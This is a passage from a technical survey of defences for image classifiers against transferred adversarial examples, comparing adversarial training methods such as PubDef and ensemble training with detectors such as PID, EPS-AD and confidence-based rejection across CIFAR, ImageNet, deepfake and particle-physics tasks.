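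### Examples from fixed models

Ordinary adversarial training computes each attack on the model being trained. PGD needs several gradient steps per batch, so developers working on ImageNet at first used single-step attacks to save time. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed how this shortcut fails. The model can lower its loss by learning to classify the altered images correctly, but also by curving its loss surface near each image so that a single step finds only weak perturbations.

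The second outcome, gradient masking, has occurred in practice. After single-step adversarial training, an Inception v3 classifier misclassified 26.6% of white-box single-step examples but 36.3% of those made on an undefended Inception v4. When the white-box attacker took a small random step before computing the gradient, the white-box error rate rose to 64.8%.

Ensemble adversarial training takes some of its examples from other models. Its loss is, in effect,

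min over θ of E [ L(θ, x, y) + L(θ, x + δ_g, y) ]

where δ_g is a perturbation computed on a model g. For each batch, the procedure picks g at random from the model in training and a few fixed models that have already finished theirs. When g is a fixed model, changing θ has no effect on δ_g. The model can't lower its loss by weakening the attack, so it has to learn to classify the image.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the result against five attack methods, run on three surrogates not used in the training and on an ensemble of all three, with a perturbation budget of 16/256. The table gives error rates on ImageNet.

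| Model and source of its training attacks | Normal images | White-box, single step | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, none | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, itself | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, itself and two fixed models | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, itself and three fixed models | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, none | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
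| Inception ResNet v2, itself | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, itself and two fixed models | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Adding the third fixed model barely helped Inception v3 against transfer attacks and made it much worse against white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from separating the attack from the model being trained, and only marginally from a greater variety of examples.

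They also prove a bound on the error under a new transfer attack, but it holds only if that attack is not much stronger on average than the ones used in training. The attacks of 2017 were a mild test of this because iterative attacks transferred poorly at the time, so the strongest in the experiment was plain FGSM. White-box iterative attacks still defeated the new models about as often as they had defeated the earlier ones.

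A 2017 public competition showed that a defence can have high average accuracy but low worst-case accuracy. The Inception ResNet v2 model came first among 70 defences in the opening round, averaging 95.3% on an easy set of images. Tramèr and colleagues then released the model, and other teams built on it. The final winner also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% on some attacks. Another entry, which randomly altered images before passing them to the released model, scored at least 53.6% on every attack.

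### An attacker with only public models

Sitawarin and colleagues report the worst case for PubDef, but only against a limited attacker. The attacker can download any public model for the same task and run any known attack on it, but can't train or fine-tune a model, run a query attack, or access the target's weights or training data. Each attack therefore combines one public model, used as a surrogate, with one algorithm, so the attacker has a finite number of options. The defender knows the same public models.

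This makes the contest a game in which the defender tries to maximize the target's accuracy. In the simplest version, the defender trains one model against each attack and picks among them at random. Suppose there are two attacks, and each model is 95% accurate against the attack it trained on and 45% accurate against the other. If the defender picks each model half the time, the expected accuracy is 70% whatever the attacker does, and no other mixture guarantees more. Sitawarin and colleagues computed the actual accuracies for PGD on four public models, and the best guaranteed average was 73.0%.

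The defender does better by training a single model on all the attacks:

min over θ of E [ L(θ, x, y) + Σᵢ πᵢ · L(θ, xᵢ, y) ]

Here xᵢ is the image altered by attack i, and πᵢ is that attack's weight. With equal weights, one model scored between 90.4% and 96.3% against each of the four attacks. No efficient method is known for solving this larger game exactly, so PubDef uses heuristics. One picks a single attack at random for each training step, and another raises the weights of attacks on which the model's loss is high.

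Because the examples never depend on θ, the developer can make them all before training starts. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that 50 epochs (passes through the training data) take as long as 26 epochs of ordinary adversarial training, and that most of that time is spent making examples that can be reused for the next model. *MAPE* (2026) goes further by training a separate defence model that can protect a new target without retraining, and tests it with a VGG-19 and a vision transformer as targets.

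### One source for each kind of training

PubDef trains against only three or four public models, depending on the dataset. Sitawarin and colleagues found that how a surrogate was trained affected the defence more than its architecture did, so they sorted the public models into four groups: natural training, adversarial training with a cap on the change to each pixel, adversarial training with a cap on the perturbation's total length, and training to withstand ordinary damage such as noise or blur. For CIFAR-10, they used one model from each group. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they used three models because they could find few public ones trained with a cap on total length.

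On CIFAR-10, leaving out one of the four groups lowered accuracy under the worst attack by very different amounts. The drop was 5.2 points without the naturally trained source, 8.0 without the source trained with a per-pixel cap, 28.5 without the one trained with a cap on total length, and 31.7 without the one trained on ordinary damage. In each case the most damaging attack came from the missing group. Using all 24 public models instead of four raised accuracy under the worst attack by only about one point and lowered accuracy on normal images by about as much.

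A poor choice of source models can remove the benefit. With four drawn at random, PubDef averaged 62.9% accuracy under the worst attack on CIFAR-10, below ordinary adversarial training. Drawing one at random from each group of models raised the average to 77.3%.

The main test combined 24 public models with 11 attack algorithms. PubDef was trained only on PGD examples from its three or four source models. In the table, "worst attack" means the combination that lowered accuracy most.

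| Dataset and training | Normal images | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-10, PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, undefended | 81.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 68.8% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-100, PubDef | 76.2% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 63.0% | 36.2% |
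| ImageNet, PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

The paper's text gives about 62% for the last figure. The difference comes from how the attacks were weighted. Equal weights gave 62.3%, and weights based on the loss gave 63.0%. On CIFAR-100, the closest competing defense was an ensemble of adversarially trained models, which scored 39.1% under the worst attack.

PubDef generalised well to attacks it had not trained on. Its accuracy against all 264 attacks was lower than against the few it trained on, by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet. Combining several public models into one surrogate didn't help the attacker on CIFAR-10, where PubDef was still 91.7% accurate against the best ensemble attack.

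Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transferred perturbations occupy a small part of the space the perturbation budget allows, so a few examples are enough to cover that part. Within each of two groups of adversarially trained models, perturbations from different models pointed in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.23 to 0.24. The average was only 0.04 among naturally trained models, so the explanation doesn't account for PubDef's resistance to attacks transferred from them.

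The worst-case result in these tests comes from applying a single attack to every image. An attacker who can submit several versions of a picture, each made with a different surrogate, needs only one of them to work. On CIFAR-10, the share of images misclassified under at least one of the 264 attacks is therefore at least 11.4%, the error rate for the worst single attack, and is probably higher.

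### Attackers outside the assumptions

A white-box PGD attack with enough steps reduces PubDef's accuracy to zero. Query attacks are nearly as damaging when PubDef is the only defence. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Square Attack, with and without a separate defence that adds random noise to every query.

| Model | No attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
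| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| Adversarial training, with noise | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |
| PubDef, with noise | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |

Adding noise makes PubDef slightly better than ordinary adversarial training against this attack, but it also cuts PubDef's advantage on normal images from 10.8 points to 3.9. Monitoring the queries could avoid that loss. In a talk on the method, Sitawarin and colleagues presented PubDef as one of three layers of defense. The other two were secret weights to stop white-box attacks, and monitoring or randomness to stop query attacks.

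The PubDef paper names two further limits. A well-funded attacker could collect images, label them with the target model's outputs, and train a private surrogate that PubDef was not trained against. Every test also caps the change to each pixel value, so the defence does not cover attackers who alter the image in other ways.

### How well ordinary adversarial training already does

Other tests suggest that ordinary adversarial training stops far more transfer attacks than PubDef's comparison implies. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested recent black-box attacks on ImageNet models with a budget of 4/255, counting an attack as successful if it changed the target's prediction. LGV, a transfer attack that varies the surrogate's weights, succeeded on 90.11% of images against an undefended ResNet-50 but on only 2.92% against an adversarially trained one. No other pure transfer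 attack did better on that model, though white-box AutoAttack succeeded on 43.84% of images and the query-based Square Attack on 16.05%.

Larger perturbation budgets didn't change the results much. At 16/255, only three attacks had success rates above 20% against the adversarially trained model. These were Square Attack, another query attack, and a hybrid that combines queries with transfer.

These attacks all used ordinary surrogates. Djilani and colleagues then repeated the experiment with robust surrogates. The targets in the table are an undefended ResNet-50 and Swin-L, a large transformer that was among the most robust models available. GHOST is a transfer attack that randomly varies the surrogate's connections, and BASES uses the target's outputs to adjust how much weight it gives each of several surrogates.

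| Attack | ResNet-50, ordinary surrogate | ResNet-50, robust surrogate | Swin-L, ordinary surrogate | Swin-L, robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GHOST | 49.36% | 17.95% | 0.53% | 8.16% |
| BASES | 81.08% | 17.94% | 1.26% | 12.55% |

Attacks transferred best when the surrogate and the target were similarly robust. Compared with ordinary surrogates, robust ones lowered success on the undefended target by about 35 points on average and raised it on defended targets by about 6. Djilani and colleagues also found that the gradients of robust models align more closely with each other than with those of ordinary models, even across very different architectures. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of 36 models, reports that adversarially trained surrogates produce more transferable attacks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that attacks transfer better between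 two defended models when their defences have made them sensitive to the same things.

The same effect can undermine a defence that mixes models. One of the targets combined a robust network with an ordinary one and ranked second under white-box AutoAttack. But it did worse than models with plain adversarial training against several transfer attacks, probably because its ordinary network resembled the attackers' surrogates.

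A transfer attack lowered the accuracy of Sitawarin and colleagues' ImageNet baseline from 63.0% to 36.2%, which is odd if such attacks change only about 3% of an adversarially trained ResNet-50's predictions. The drop was probably this large because the baseline was among the attacker's surrogates. Their list of 24 ImageNet models includes an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from the same research team as the baseline. Djilani and colleagues list that team's ResNet-50 at 34.96% accuracy under white-box attack, close to the 36.2% under transfer attack. The CIFAR-100 list also seems to include its baseline, but the CIFAR-10 list does not.

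The comparison is still fair for an operator who would otherwise deploy a public robust model unchanged. A private model trained the same way would probably score much higher than 36.2%. But PubDef would be unlikely to lose to it on ImageNet, because PubDef's accuracy under the worst attack equals the baseline's accuracy on normal images. On CIFAR-100 the true margin is uncertain. The 20-point margin on CIFAR-10 is the strongest evidence that training on transferred examples beats ordinary adversarial training against outside attackers.

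### Protection without adversarial examples

A developer can get some resistance to transferred examples just by changing the training settings. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2026) varied the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and three other settings. They attacked each CIFAR-10 model with examples made jointly on ten surrogates, and separately with 500 queries of Square Attack, both with perturbations of up to 8/255.

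| Training of a single ResNet-18 | Normal images | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| Learning rate 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| Best combination of settings | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

Zimmer and Karame attribute the opposite trends to the model's smoothness. A low learning rate tends to produce a loss that curves more sharply as the input changes. The target's gradient then aligns less with the surrogates' gradients, so examples made on the surrogates transfer less often. But sharp curvature also lets a smaller change fool the model, which helps an attacker who searches by querying it.

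Adversarial training remained well ahead of tuning against both transfer and query attacks, with almost the same accuracy on normal images. Its disadvantage is training time, up to 40 hours on a graphics processor per model, whereas the tuned settings shortened training. Tuning came closer when the developer split the data among several models and averaged their outputs. The best such ensemble scored 62% under transfer attacks and 44% under query attacks, 7 and 24 points behind adversarial training.

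On ImageNet, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 was a poor tradeoff. It raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 11% to 20% but cut accuracy on normal images from 69% to 47%. All ten CIFAR-10 surrogates used default settings, so it is unknown how much of the benefit would remain if the attacker also trained surrogates with a low learning rate.

### New data

PubDef's tests use images from the dataset the target was trained on. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) also tests on a second dataset. Its targets are five classifiers that distinguish real faces from fake ones. The field calls these classifiers detectors, but here they are the models under attack. All five were trained on FaceForensics++ and were attacked with images from both that dataset and Celeb-DF-V2, whose fakes were made with a different method.

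The researchers retrained each classifier on 80% normal and 20% adversarial images, using PGD, FGSM and an attack designed for deepfake classifiers. The table gives the share of attacked images that the target misclassified when the attacker used a different architecture, averaged over the three attacks.

| Adversarial images used in training | Same collection | New collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 55.8% |
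| PGD, on the target's own architecture | 34.2% | 59.9% |
| PGD, on several architectures | 14.4% | 54.1% |
| All three attacks, on the target's own architecture | 20.1% | 60.8% |
| All three attacks, on several architectures | 6.2% | 57.0% |

On familiar data, training with a wider range of surrogates helped a lot against attacks and only slightly lowered the AUC on normal images, from 95.4% to 94.3%. On the new collection, the same training did not help against attacks, although the AUC on normal images rose from 79.8% to 82.9%. Training on FGSM examples alone raised the error rate under attack from 55.8% to 66.0%.

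The attacks probably did not cause all of the error on the new collection. The measure includes every attacked image that the target misclassifies, even those it would have misclassified without the attack, and the classifiers were already much less accurate on this collection. The failure to improve should still concern an operator whose users send pictures unlike the training data.

Unfamiliar attack methods were also harder to resist than in PubDef's tests. When Serrano and colleagues left one of the three attacks out of training, that attack still fooled other architectures about 39% to 40% of the time on the original collection. This was well below the 56.5% to 89.8% before retraining, but about twice the average when training included all three.

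This benchmark used only attacks generated on the original classifiers, before adversarial training. Even the scenario the paper calls white-box used examples made on the unhardened target. Djilani and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker who used hardened surrogates against the hardened classifiers would succeed more than 6.2% of the time.

### What is left for a detector

Even when its assumptions hold, PubDef leaves errors for a detector to catch. The worst attack raises its error rate by 7.5 points on CIFAR-10 (from 3.9% to 11.4%), 15.6 points on ImageNet and 25.4 points on CIFAR-100. Without a detector, all of the resulting errors are undetected harmful examples.

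The attacks that work best against PubDef may also be the hardest to detect. Public models adversarially trained with a cap on the change to each pixel produced stronger attacks on PubDef than the other groups of public models did, clearly on CIFAR-100 and slightly on the other two datasets. Gao and colleagues' detectors did badly on examples from adversarially trained surrogates, though those tests used a naturally trained target.

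Private surrogates leave a wider gap. To train one, an attacker labels a large set of images by querying the target. These images differ from one another, so a monitor that checks for near-copies finds few. Keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent this, and PubDef wasn't designed for it, so a detector that checks each image separately would be the only remaining layer that could stop the attack.

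## Does a detector add protection to an adversarially trained model?

A detector can protect an adversarially trained model only from the errors the model still makes, and transfer attacks may cause few of them. Han and colleagues ran the most direct test so far, using an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. One detector had an AUC of about 95% on transferred examples, while the others did little better than guessing. But only 3.48% of the transferred attacks had fooled the model, and the successful detector relies on a second classifier that is much more accurate than the model it protects.

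### The error that remains

Suppose an attack makes the model wrong on a share e of all images, and the detector flags a share d of those errors. The undetected error is

U = e · (1 − d)

This is the share of undetected harmful examples again, but it also counts images that the model would have misclassified without an attack. The detector also refuses some normal images. If the model classifies a share A of normal images correctly and the detector refuses a share f of those, the system loses correct answers on a share A · f of normal images.

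On ImageNet, PubDef has 37% error under attack and 78.6% accuracy on normal images. Adding a detector no better than chance, set to a 5% false alarm rate, would reject 5% of all images. This would remove 1.9 points of error under attack and lower accuracy on normal images by 3.9 points. A detector that catches half of the errors at the same false alarm rate would remove 18.5 points of error for the same loss of accuracy.

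The comparison also depends on how common attacks are. If 1% of a million inputs are attacks, the better detector prevents 1,850 errors but rejects about 38,900 normal images that the model would have classified correctly. That is 21 rejected images for each error prevented. On an undefended model with 80.4% normal accuracy and 100% error under attack, the ratio would be about 8 to 1. False alarms are harder to justify on an adversarially trained model because the detector has fewer errors to prevent.

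The attacker may also change methods once a detector is added. Suppose attack 1 fools the model on 37% of images and the detector catches 80% of those, while attack 2 fools it on 20% and the detector catches 10% of those. Attack 1 is stronger against the model alone, but it fools the model undetected on only 7.4% of images, compared with 18% for attack 2. A fair test has to find the attack with the highest U, which may not be the one with the highest e.

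Adversarial training also changes which inputs a detector should refuse. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) notes that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models classify more than half of adversarial inputs correctly. It therefore argues that a system should refuse inputs the model is likely to misclassify, whether or not anyone has attacked them. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) similarly warns against refusing many slightly altered inputs that the model could have classified correctly.

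### Asking a second model

The detector that did best in Han and colleagues' tests is their own Prediction Inconsistency Detector (PID). It passes each image to the target model f and to a second classifier g, which has a different architecture or different training. If y is the label that f predicts, the score is

I(x) = 1 − g_y(x)

where g_y(x) is the probability that the second model gives to that label. Suppose the target correctly labels a normal picture "cat" and the second model gives "cat" a probability of 0.97. The score is 0.03. If an attack makes the target answer "dog" and the second model gives "dog" only 0.02, the score is 0.98. PID needs no adversarial examples for training, and the operator can set its threshold on normal images.

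PID works only if the attack doesn't make the second model give the same wrong answer. When Han and colleagues attacked a naturally trained VGG19, they found that a naturally trained ResNet34 often gave the same wrong labels with high confidence. An adversarially trained ResNet34, a vision transformer and CLIP gave those labels much lower probabilities. Han and colleagues chose the transformer, a ViT-L/16, as the default second model.

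PID ignores how confident the target model is, which is an advantage after adversarial training. Suppose an adversarially trained target gives a normal cat picture probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while the second model gives 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005. Both models are right and PID's score is 0.01, but the absolute differences between the two lists sum to 0.98. Han and colleagues tested this sum as a detection score in ten attack settings on CIFAR-10. Its average AUC was 98.96% for the naturally trained target and 78.94% for the adversarially trained one, while PID averaged 99.29% and 99.30%, respectively.

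### Natural and adversarial training compared

Han and colleagues compared PID with feature squeezing, SID and two detectors based on diffusion models, which are networks that learn to remove noise from images. DiffPure was designed as a defence that adds noise to an image, cleans it with a diffusion model and then classifies the cleaned image. Han and colleagues turned it into a detector by adding up the differences between the target's probabilities before and after cleaning.

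EPS-AD uses a diffusion model to estimate how an image would have to change to look more like a normal one, averaged over several noise levels. It then uses the maximum mean discrepancy to compare this estimate with those for normal images. The comparison requires training on adversarial examples, and Han and colleagues used FGSM examples with a budget of 1/255, made on a ResNet101 when the target was a ResNet50.

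The transfer attack in these tests, VNI-FGSM, refines FGSM with many steps and smoothed gradients. The surrogate was a naturally trained VGG13 for the VGG19 target on CIFAR-10 and a naturally trained ResNet152 for the ResNet50 target on ImageNet. The table gives AUCs for the transferred examples.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, natural target | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained target | ImageNet, natural target | ImageNet, adversarially trained target |
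|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 71.42% | 50.88% | 74.75% | 62.77% |
| DiffPure | 96.92% | 52.77% | 96.30% | 62.18% |
| SID, trained on attacks on a VGG16 | 73.03% | 52.49% | Not tested | Not tested |
| SID, trained on the same attack and target | 85.65% | 62.88% | Not tested | Not tested |
| EPS-AD | Not tested | Not tested | 99.38% | 100.00% |
| PID | 97.02% | 94.90% | 98.11% | 92.23% |

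SID's 62.88% comes from an idealised test that requires the operator to know the attack in advance. Its 52.49% is the better figure to compare with the other detectors.

Han and colleagues give two reasons for the drops. An adversarially trained model is less overconfident, so its outputs change less when an input is cleaned or squeezed. It also leaves fewer successful adversarial examples to train a detector on. The second reason can apply to SID, but not to feature squeezing or DiffPure, which don't train on adversarial examples.

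EPS-AD's average AUC on ImageNet rose from 85.80% to 91.53% when the target model was adversarially trained. The gains were largest on attacks that search for a small change instead of using a fixed budget. On DeepFool, for example, AUC rose from 55.48% to 94.36%. A likely reason is that fooling a robust model takes a larger change, which is easier to detect from the image alone.

A detector that works well on transfer attacks can work poorly on query attacks. On the adversarially trained ImageNet model, EPS-AD had an AUC of 66.03% on Square Attack, compared with 96.90% for PID. An operator who uses EPS-AD would still need to monitor queries.

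### Few errors to catch

The adversarially trained VGG19 classified 74.19% of normal CIFAR-10 images correctly. Han and colleagues attacked only those images, and the transfer attack fooled the model on 3.48% of them. White-box PGD fooled it on 4.92% with a budget of 1/255, one-eighth of the transfer attack's budget. Some of the images on which the transfer attack succeeded may already have been close to the decision boundary.

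Per 10,000 test images, the transfer attack caused about 258 errors, or 2.6 percentage points. PID at a 5% false alarm rate would refuse about 371 normal images that the model classifies correctly, or 3.7 points. Even if PID caught every successful attack, it would refuse more correct answers than it prevented errors from the attack. It would be worth using only if errors are worse than refusals or if it also catches many of the model's ordinary errors.

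The AUCs for this attack seem to describe only successful examples. PID's AUC on the 1/255 PGD attack was 99.87%, which would be hard to explain if the 95% of attacks that failed were included, because the second model would usually agree with the target's correct label on those. If so, the other detectors did miss harmful examples, but the AUCs depend on small samples. CIFAR-10 had about 258 successful transferred examples. ImageNet had about 92, since the attack fooled the adversarially trained model on 9.24% of 1,000 images. EPS-AD's AUC on ImageNet was 100%, but it could still miss a few percent of successful examples in a larger test.

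EPS-AD doesn't use the target model's prediction, so it would probably flag most failed attacks along with the successful ones. On ImageNet, about nine in ten of its alarms under this transfer attack would then be for images the model classified correctly. PID would accept many of those images, because both models usually label them correctly. An operator who wants to know about attacks might prefer EPS-AD, and one who wants as many correct answers as possible would probably prefer PID.

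For some operators, a detector may also be an alternative to adversarial training that sacrifices less accuracy on normal images. The naturally trained VGG19 classified 92.21% of normal images correctly, 18 points more than the adversarially trained one. Adding PID at a 5% false alarm rate would lower that figure by only 4.6 points. But the transfer attack fooled the naturally trained model on 89.35% of the images, so the system would mostly refuse attacked images, whereas the adversarially trained model classified most of them correctly. Han and colleagues publish AUCs without detection rates, so we can't calculate how many harmful examples PID would miss.

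### The second model as the classifier

The ViT-L/16 that PID uses classified 98.35% of normal CIFAR-10 images correctly, 24 percentage points more than the adversarially trained VGG19. An operator who can run it on every input could use its answers directly.

On normal images, using the second model (the transformer) alone looks clearly better than using PID. The transformer is right on 98.35% of images and wrong on 1.65%. If the threshold on PID's score is 0.5 or lower, the system accepts an answer only when both models predict the same label, so it can be right on at most 74.19% of images and wrong on at most 1.65%. PID would therefore lose at least 24 percentage points of correct answers to avoid at most 1.65 points of error.

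Requiring the two models to agree is more valuable under attack. The combined system makes an undetected error only when both models make the same error, so its undetected error rate can't exceed the transformer's error rate. When an attack fools the transformer, the adversarially trained VGG19 can expose the error by disagreeing. Han and colleagues do not report the transformer's accuracy under attack, so how much this helps is unknown.

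The naturally trained transformer would probably fail a direct white-box attack. It might do well against adversarial examples made on ordinary convolutional networks, but attackers could switch to transformer surrogates once they knew the operator had deployed one. A fair comparison would test PID, the transformer alone and an average of the two models' outputs, each against attacks chosen for it.

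Other second models also worked. For transferred examples against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 target, CLIP gave an AUC of 93.43% and an adversarially trained ResNet34 gave 86.47%. On ImageNet, an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-S gave 94.03% and CLIP gave 93.39%, both slightly better than the transformer. CLIP is convenient because the operator doesn't have to train it on the task.

### Attacking both models at once

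Han and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker with the weights of both models. The attacker chooses a wrong label t and looks for a perturbation r within the budget that makes both models predict it:

minimise L(f(x + r), t) + λ · L(g(x + r), t)

The weight λ sets how much effort goes into fooling the second model. Han and colleagues ran PGD with λ = 1 and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Target | AUC on ordinary PGD | AUC on the adaptive attack |
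|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, natural training | 98.54% | 58.13% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 99.68% | 87.19% |
| ImageNet, natural training | 98.54% | 79.28% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 96.17% | 86.00% |

Adversarial training helped the detector because a perturbation that fools the transformer seldom fools a robust network in the same way. This is the best evidence that the two defences can strengthen each other, but it comes from one form of attack with one value of λ, and a stronger attacker would try several. Vashagh and Razavi-Far note that adaptive attackers can often bypass detectors that look reliable against other attackers.

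An outside attacker without the target's weights might still have the second model's. Han and colleagues used publicly available transformer weights on ImageNet, so an attacker could download the same model and combine it with a robust surrogate for the target. Djilani and colleagues found that attacks built on robust surrogates transfer better to robust targets, but Han and colleagues used only naturally trained surrogates. PID's results of 94.90% and 92.23% were therefore not measured against the transfer attack most likely to defeat it.

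### Refusing when the model is unsure

The detector that needs the least computation is the target model's own confidence, the probability it gives to its predicted label. Pang and colleagues tested this on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, with a threshold that refuses at most 5% of correctly classified images. Under a ten-step white-box PGD attack, accuracy on the accepted images was 57.23%, up from 53.58% without refusals. If the threshold refused exactly 5% of the correctly classified images under attack, it also refused about 18% of the misclassified ones.

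The same threshold rule would raise accuracy to 88.75% if it could use the probability that the model gives to the true label. The true label is unknown when the model is in use, so Pang and colleagues trained a small extra network to estimate that probability by adjusting the model's confidence. Against a longer PGD attack, this raised accuracy on accepted images from 57.30% to 58.21%.

They also applied older detectors to the adversarially trained model. Under the longer attack, accuracy on accepted images was 54.92% with LID and 52.67% with a Mahalanobis-type detector. The AUCs were 66.0% and 46.1%, compared with 76.8% for plain confidence. These AUCs measure how well each score separates correct answers from wrong ones among attacked images, so they aren't comparable with Han and colleagues' figures. Still, they suggest that fitting LID or Mahalanobis to an adversarially trained model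 works less well than rejecting the model's least confident answers.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, changed the training so that confidence would become a better detector. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the model to be confident in the correct label everywhere within the budget. Stutz and colleagues instead teach it to become less confident as the perturbation δ grows. For K classes, the target probabilities in training are

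ỹ = λ(δ) · onehot(y) + (1 − λ(δ)) · 1/K

λ(δ) = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖ / ε))^ρ

Here onehot(y) gives probability 1 to the correct class and 0 to the others, ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any pixel value, and ρ sets how fast confidence falls as the perturbation grows. With ten classes and ρ = 10, a perturbation at a tenth of the budget has λ = 0.35, so the model should give the correct class a probability of 0.41. At half the budget, λ is about 0.001, and the model should spread its probability almost evenly over the ten classes. Half of each training batch is normal images, on which the model should stay confident.

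The training attack also changes to search for the perturbation that gives any wrong class the highest confidence, because a low-confidence wrong answer would not pass the threshold. Stutz and colleagues set that threshold to keep 99% of the correctly classified normal images. They measured the error among images for which the attacker could find a version that passed the threshold. The table shows this error for CIFAR-10, under the worst of several white-box and query attacks. The robust models had trained on the type of perturbation used in the first attack column, but not the type used in the second.

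| Model or detector | Error on normal images, nothing refused | Up to 0.03 per pixel value | Total length up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural training | 8.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Adversarial training | 19.4% | 59.9% | 98.3% |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 10.1% | 68.4% | 52.2% |
| LID on a natural model | 6.4% | 99.0% | 70.6% |
| Mahalanobis on a natural model | 6.4% | 94.1% | 90.6% |

Confidence-calibrated training did worse than ordinary adversarial training on the familiar attack, but far better on the unfamiliar one and on normal images. On house numbers, it also did better on the familiar attack, with 39.1% error against 48.3%. The 39.1% figure combines 84 runs of seven attacks. The strongest single run produced 23.6% error, so a test with one attack run would have made the method look much stronger.

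Pang and colleagues measured a confidence-calibrated model's accuracy on accepted CIFAR-10 images at 51.68% under PGD, but only 34.21% under a later attack that tries several wrong classes in turn. A model that learned a refusal rule together with its classifier during ordinary adversarial training had 55.02% accuracy under the later attack.

Confidence-calibrated training may be poorly suited to transfer attacks. It teaches the model to lose confidence on altered images even when its top answer is correct, so the system may refuse many transferred examples that it would have classified correctly. If transferred examples mostly fool an ordinary adversarially trained model on images near its decision boundary, that model's plain confidence could be more useful against these attacks. Neither Stutz and colleagues' main experiments nor Pang and colleagues' tests include transfer attacks.

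### A comparison from particle physics

*Shapes are not enough* (Bechtle, Flek and colleagues, 2026) compares a detector with adversarial training on the same transferred examples. The classifier uses 30 measurements of a simulated particle collision to decide whether the collision produced a Higgs boson. Physicists want to know how wrong such a classifier could be if the simulation had errors that their usual checks would miss; they don't expect anyone to attack it.

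Those checks compare the distribution of each measurement, and the correlations between pairs, in simulated and real data. The attack, CONSERVAttack, therefore changes the measurements in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, but picks changes that keep

α · D + β · C

as small as possible. D measures how much the distributions change over the whole dataset, C measures the change in the correlations, and α and β are weights.

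Bechtle and colleagues trained ten networks with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights. They made adversarial examples on each network and tested them on the others. The examples changed the original networks' answers about 70% of the time, a figure that is slightly higher because it includes each network's own examples. After several rounds of adversarial training, the rate was about 20% on average, or 15% using the best round for each network. With a detector on the original network instead of adversarial training, 5% to 8% of the examples both changed the answer and went undetected.

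The detectors therefore missed only about 7% to 11% of the successful examples, even though each had trained on examples from its own run. In image tests, by contrast, LID detectors trained on PGD failed on examples from a near-copy of the target. The physics detector is a neural network that takes all 30 measurements directly as input, so it doesn't depend on the target's activations.

These rates make the detector look too good by comparison, because an adversarially trained network answers every input, while a detector rejects some normal ones. Bechtle and colleagues do not state the false alarm rate for the Higgs task. On a second task, classifying particle jets, the detector accepted only about 80% of normal events at strict thresholds. The attacks were also made on the original networks, so the test doesn't show how well adversarial training would resist attacks made on adversarially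 trained networks.

Bechtle and colleagues did not combine detection with adversarial training. If the detector missed the same share of an adversarially trained network's errors, the undetected error rate would be about 1% to 2%. But the examples that still fool such a network may be harder to detect than average, so the true rate could be higher.

### What a robust detector would imply

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a limit on how much easier detection can be than classification. He calls a detector robust on an image x if the system classifies x correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε, either classifies it correctly or refuses it. Any such detector can be turned into a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2:

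1. Given an input x̂, run the detector. If it accepts x̂, return the system's label.
2. If it refuses x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return that input's label.

Suppose an attacker moved x by at most ε/2 to make x̂. Any input x′ found in the second step is within ε/2 of x̂, so it is at most ε from x. The detector is robust at that distance, so if it accepts x′, the label is correct. The search always has an input to find, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. By the same reasoning, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

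This classifier is impractical because it must check every input in the region, which is an intractable optimisation problem for a neural network. Tramèr instead uses the result to judge claims about detectors. Current robust classifiers seem to be limited more by data than by computing power, so a claim about a detector is suspect if it implies a far better classifier, even a very slow one.

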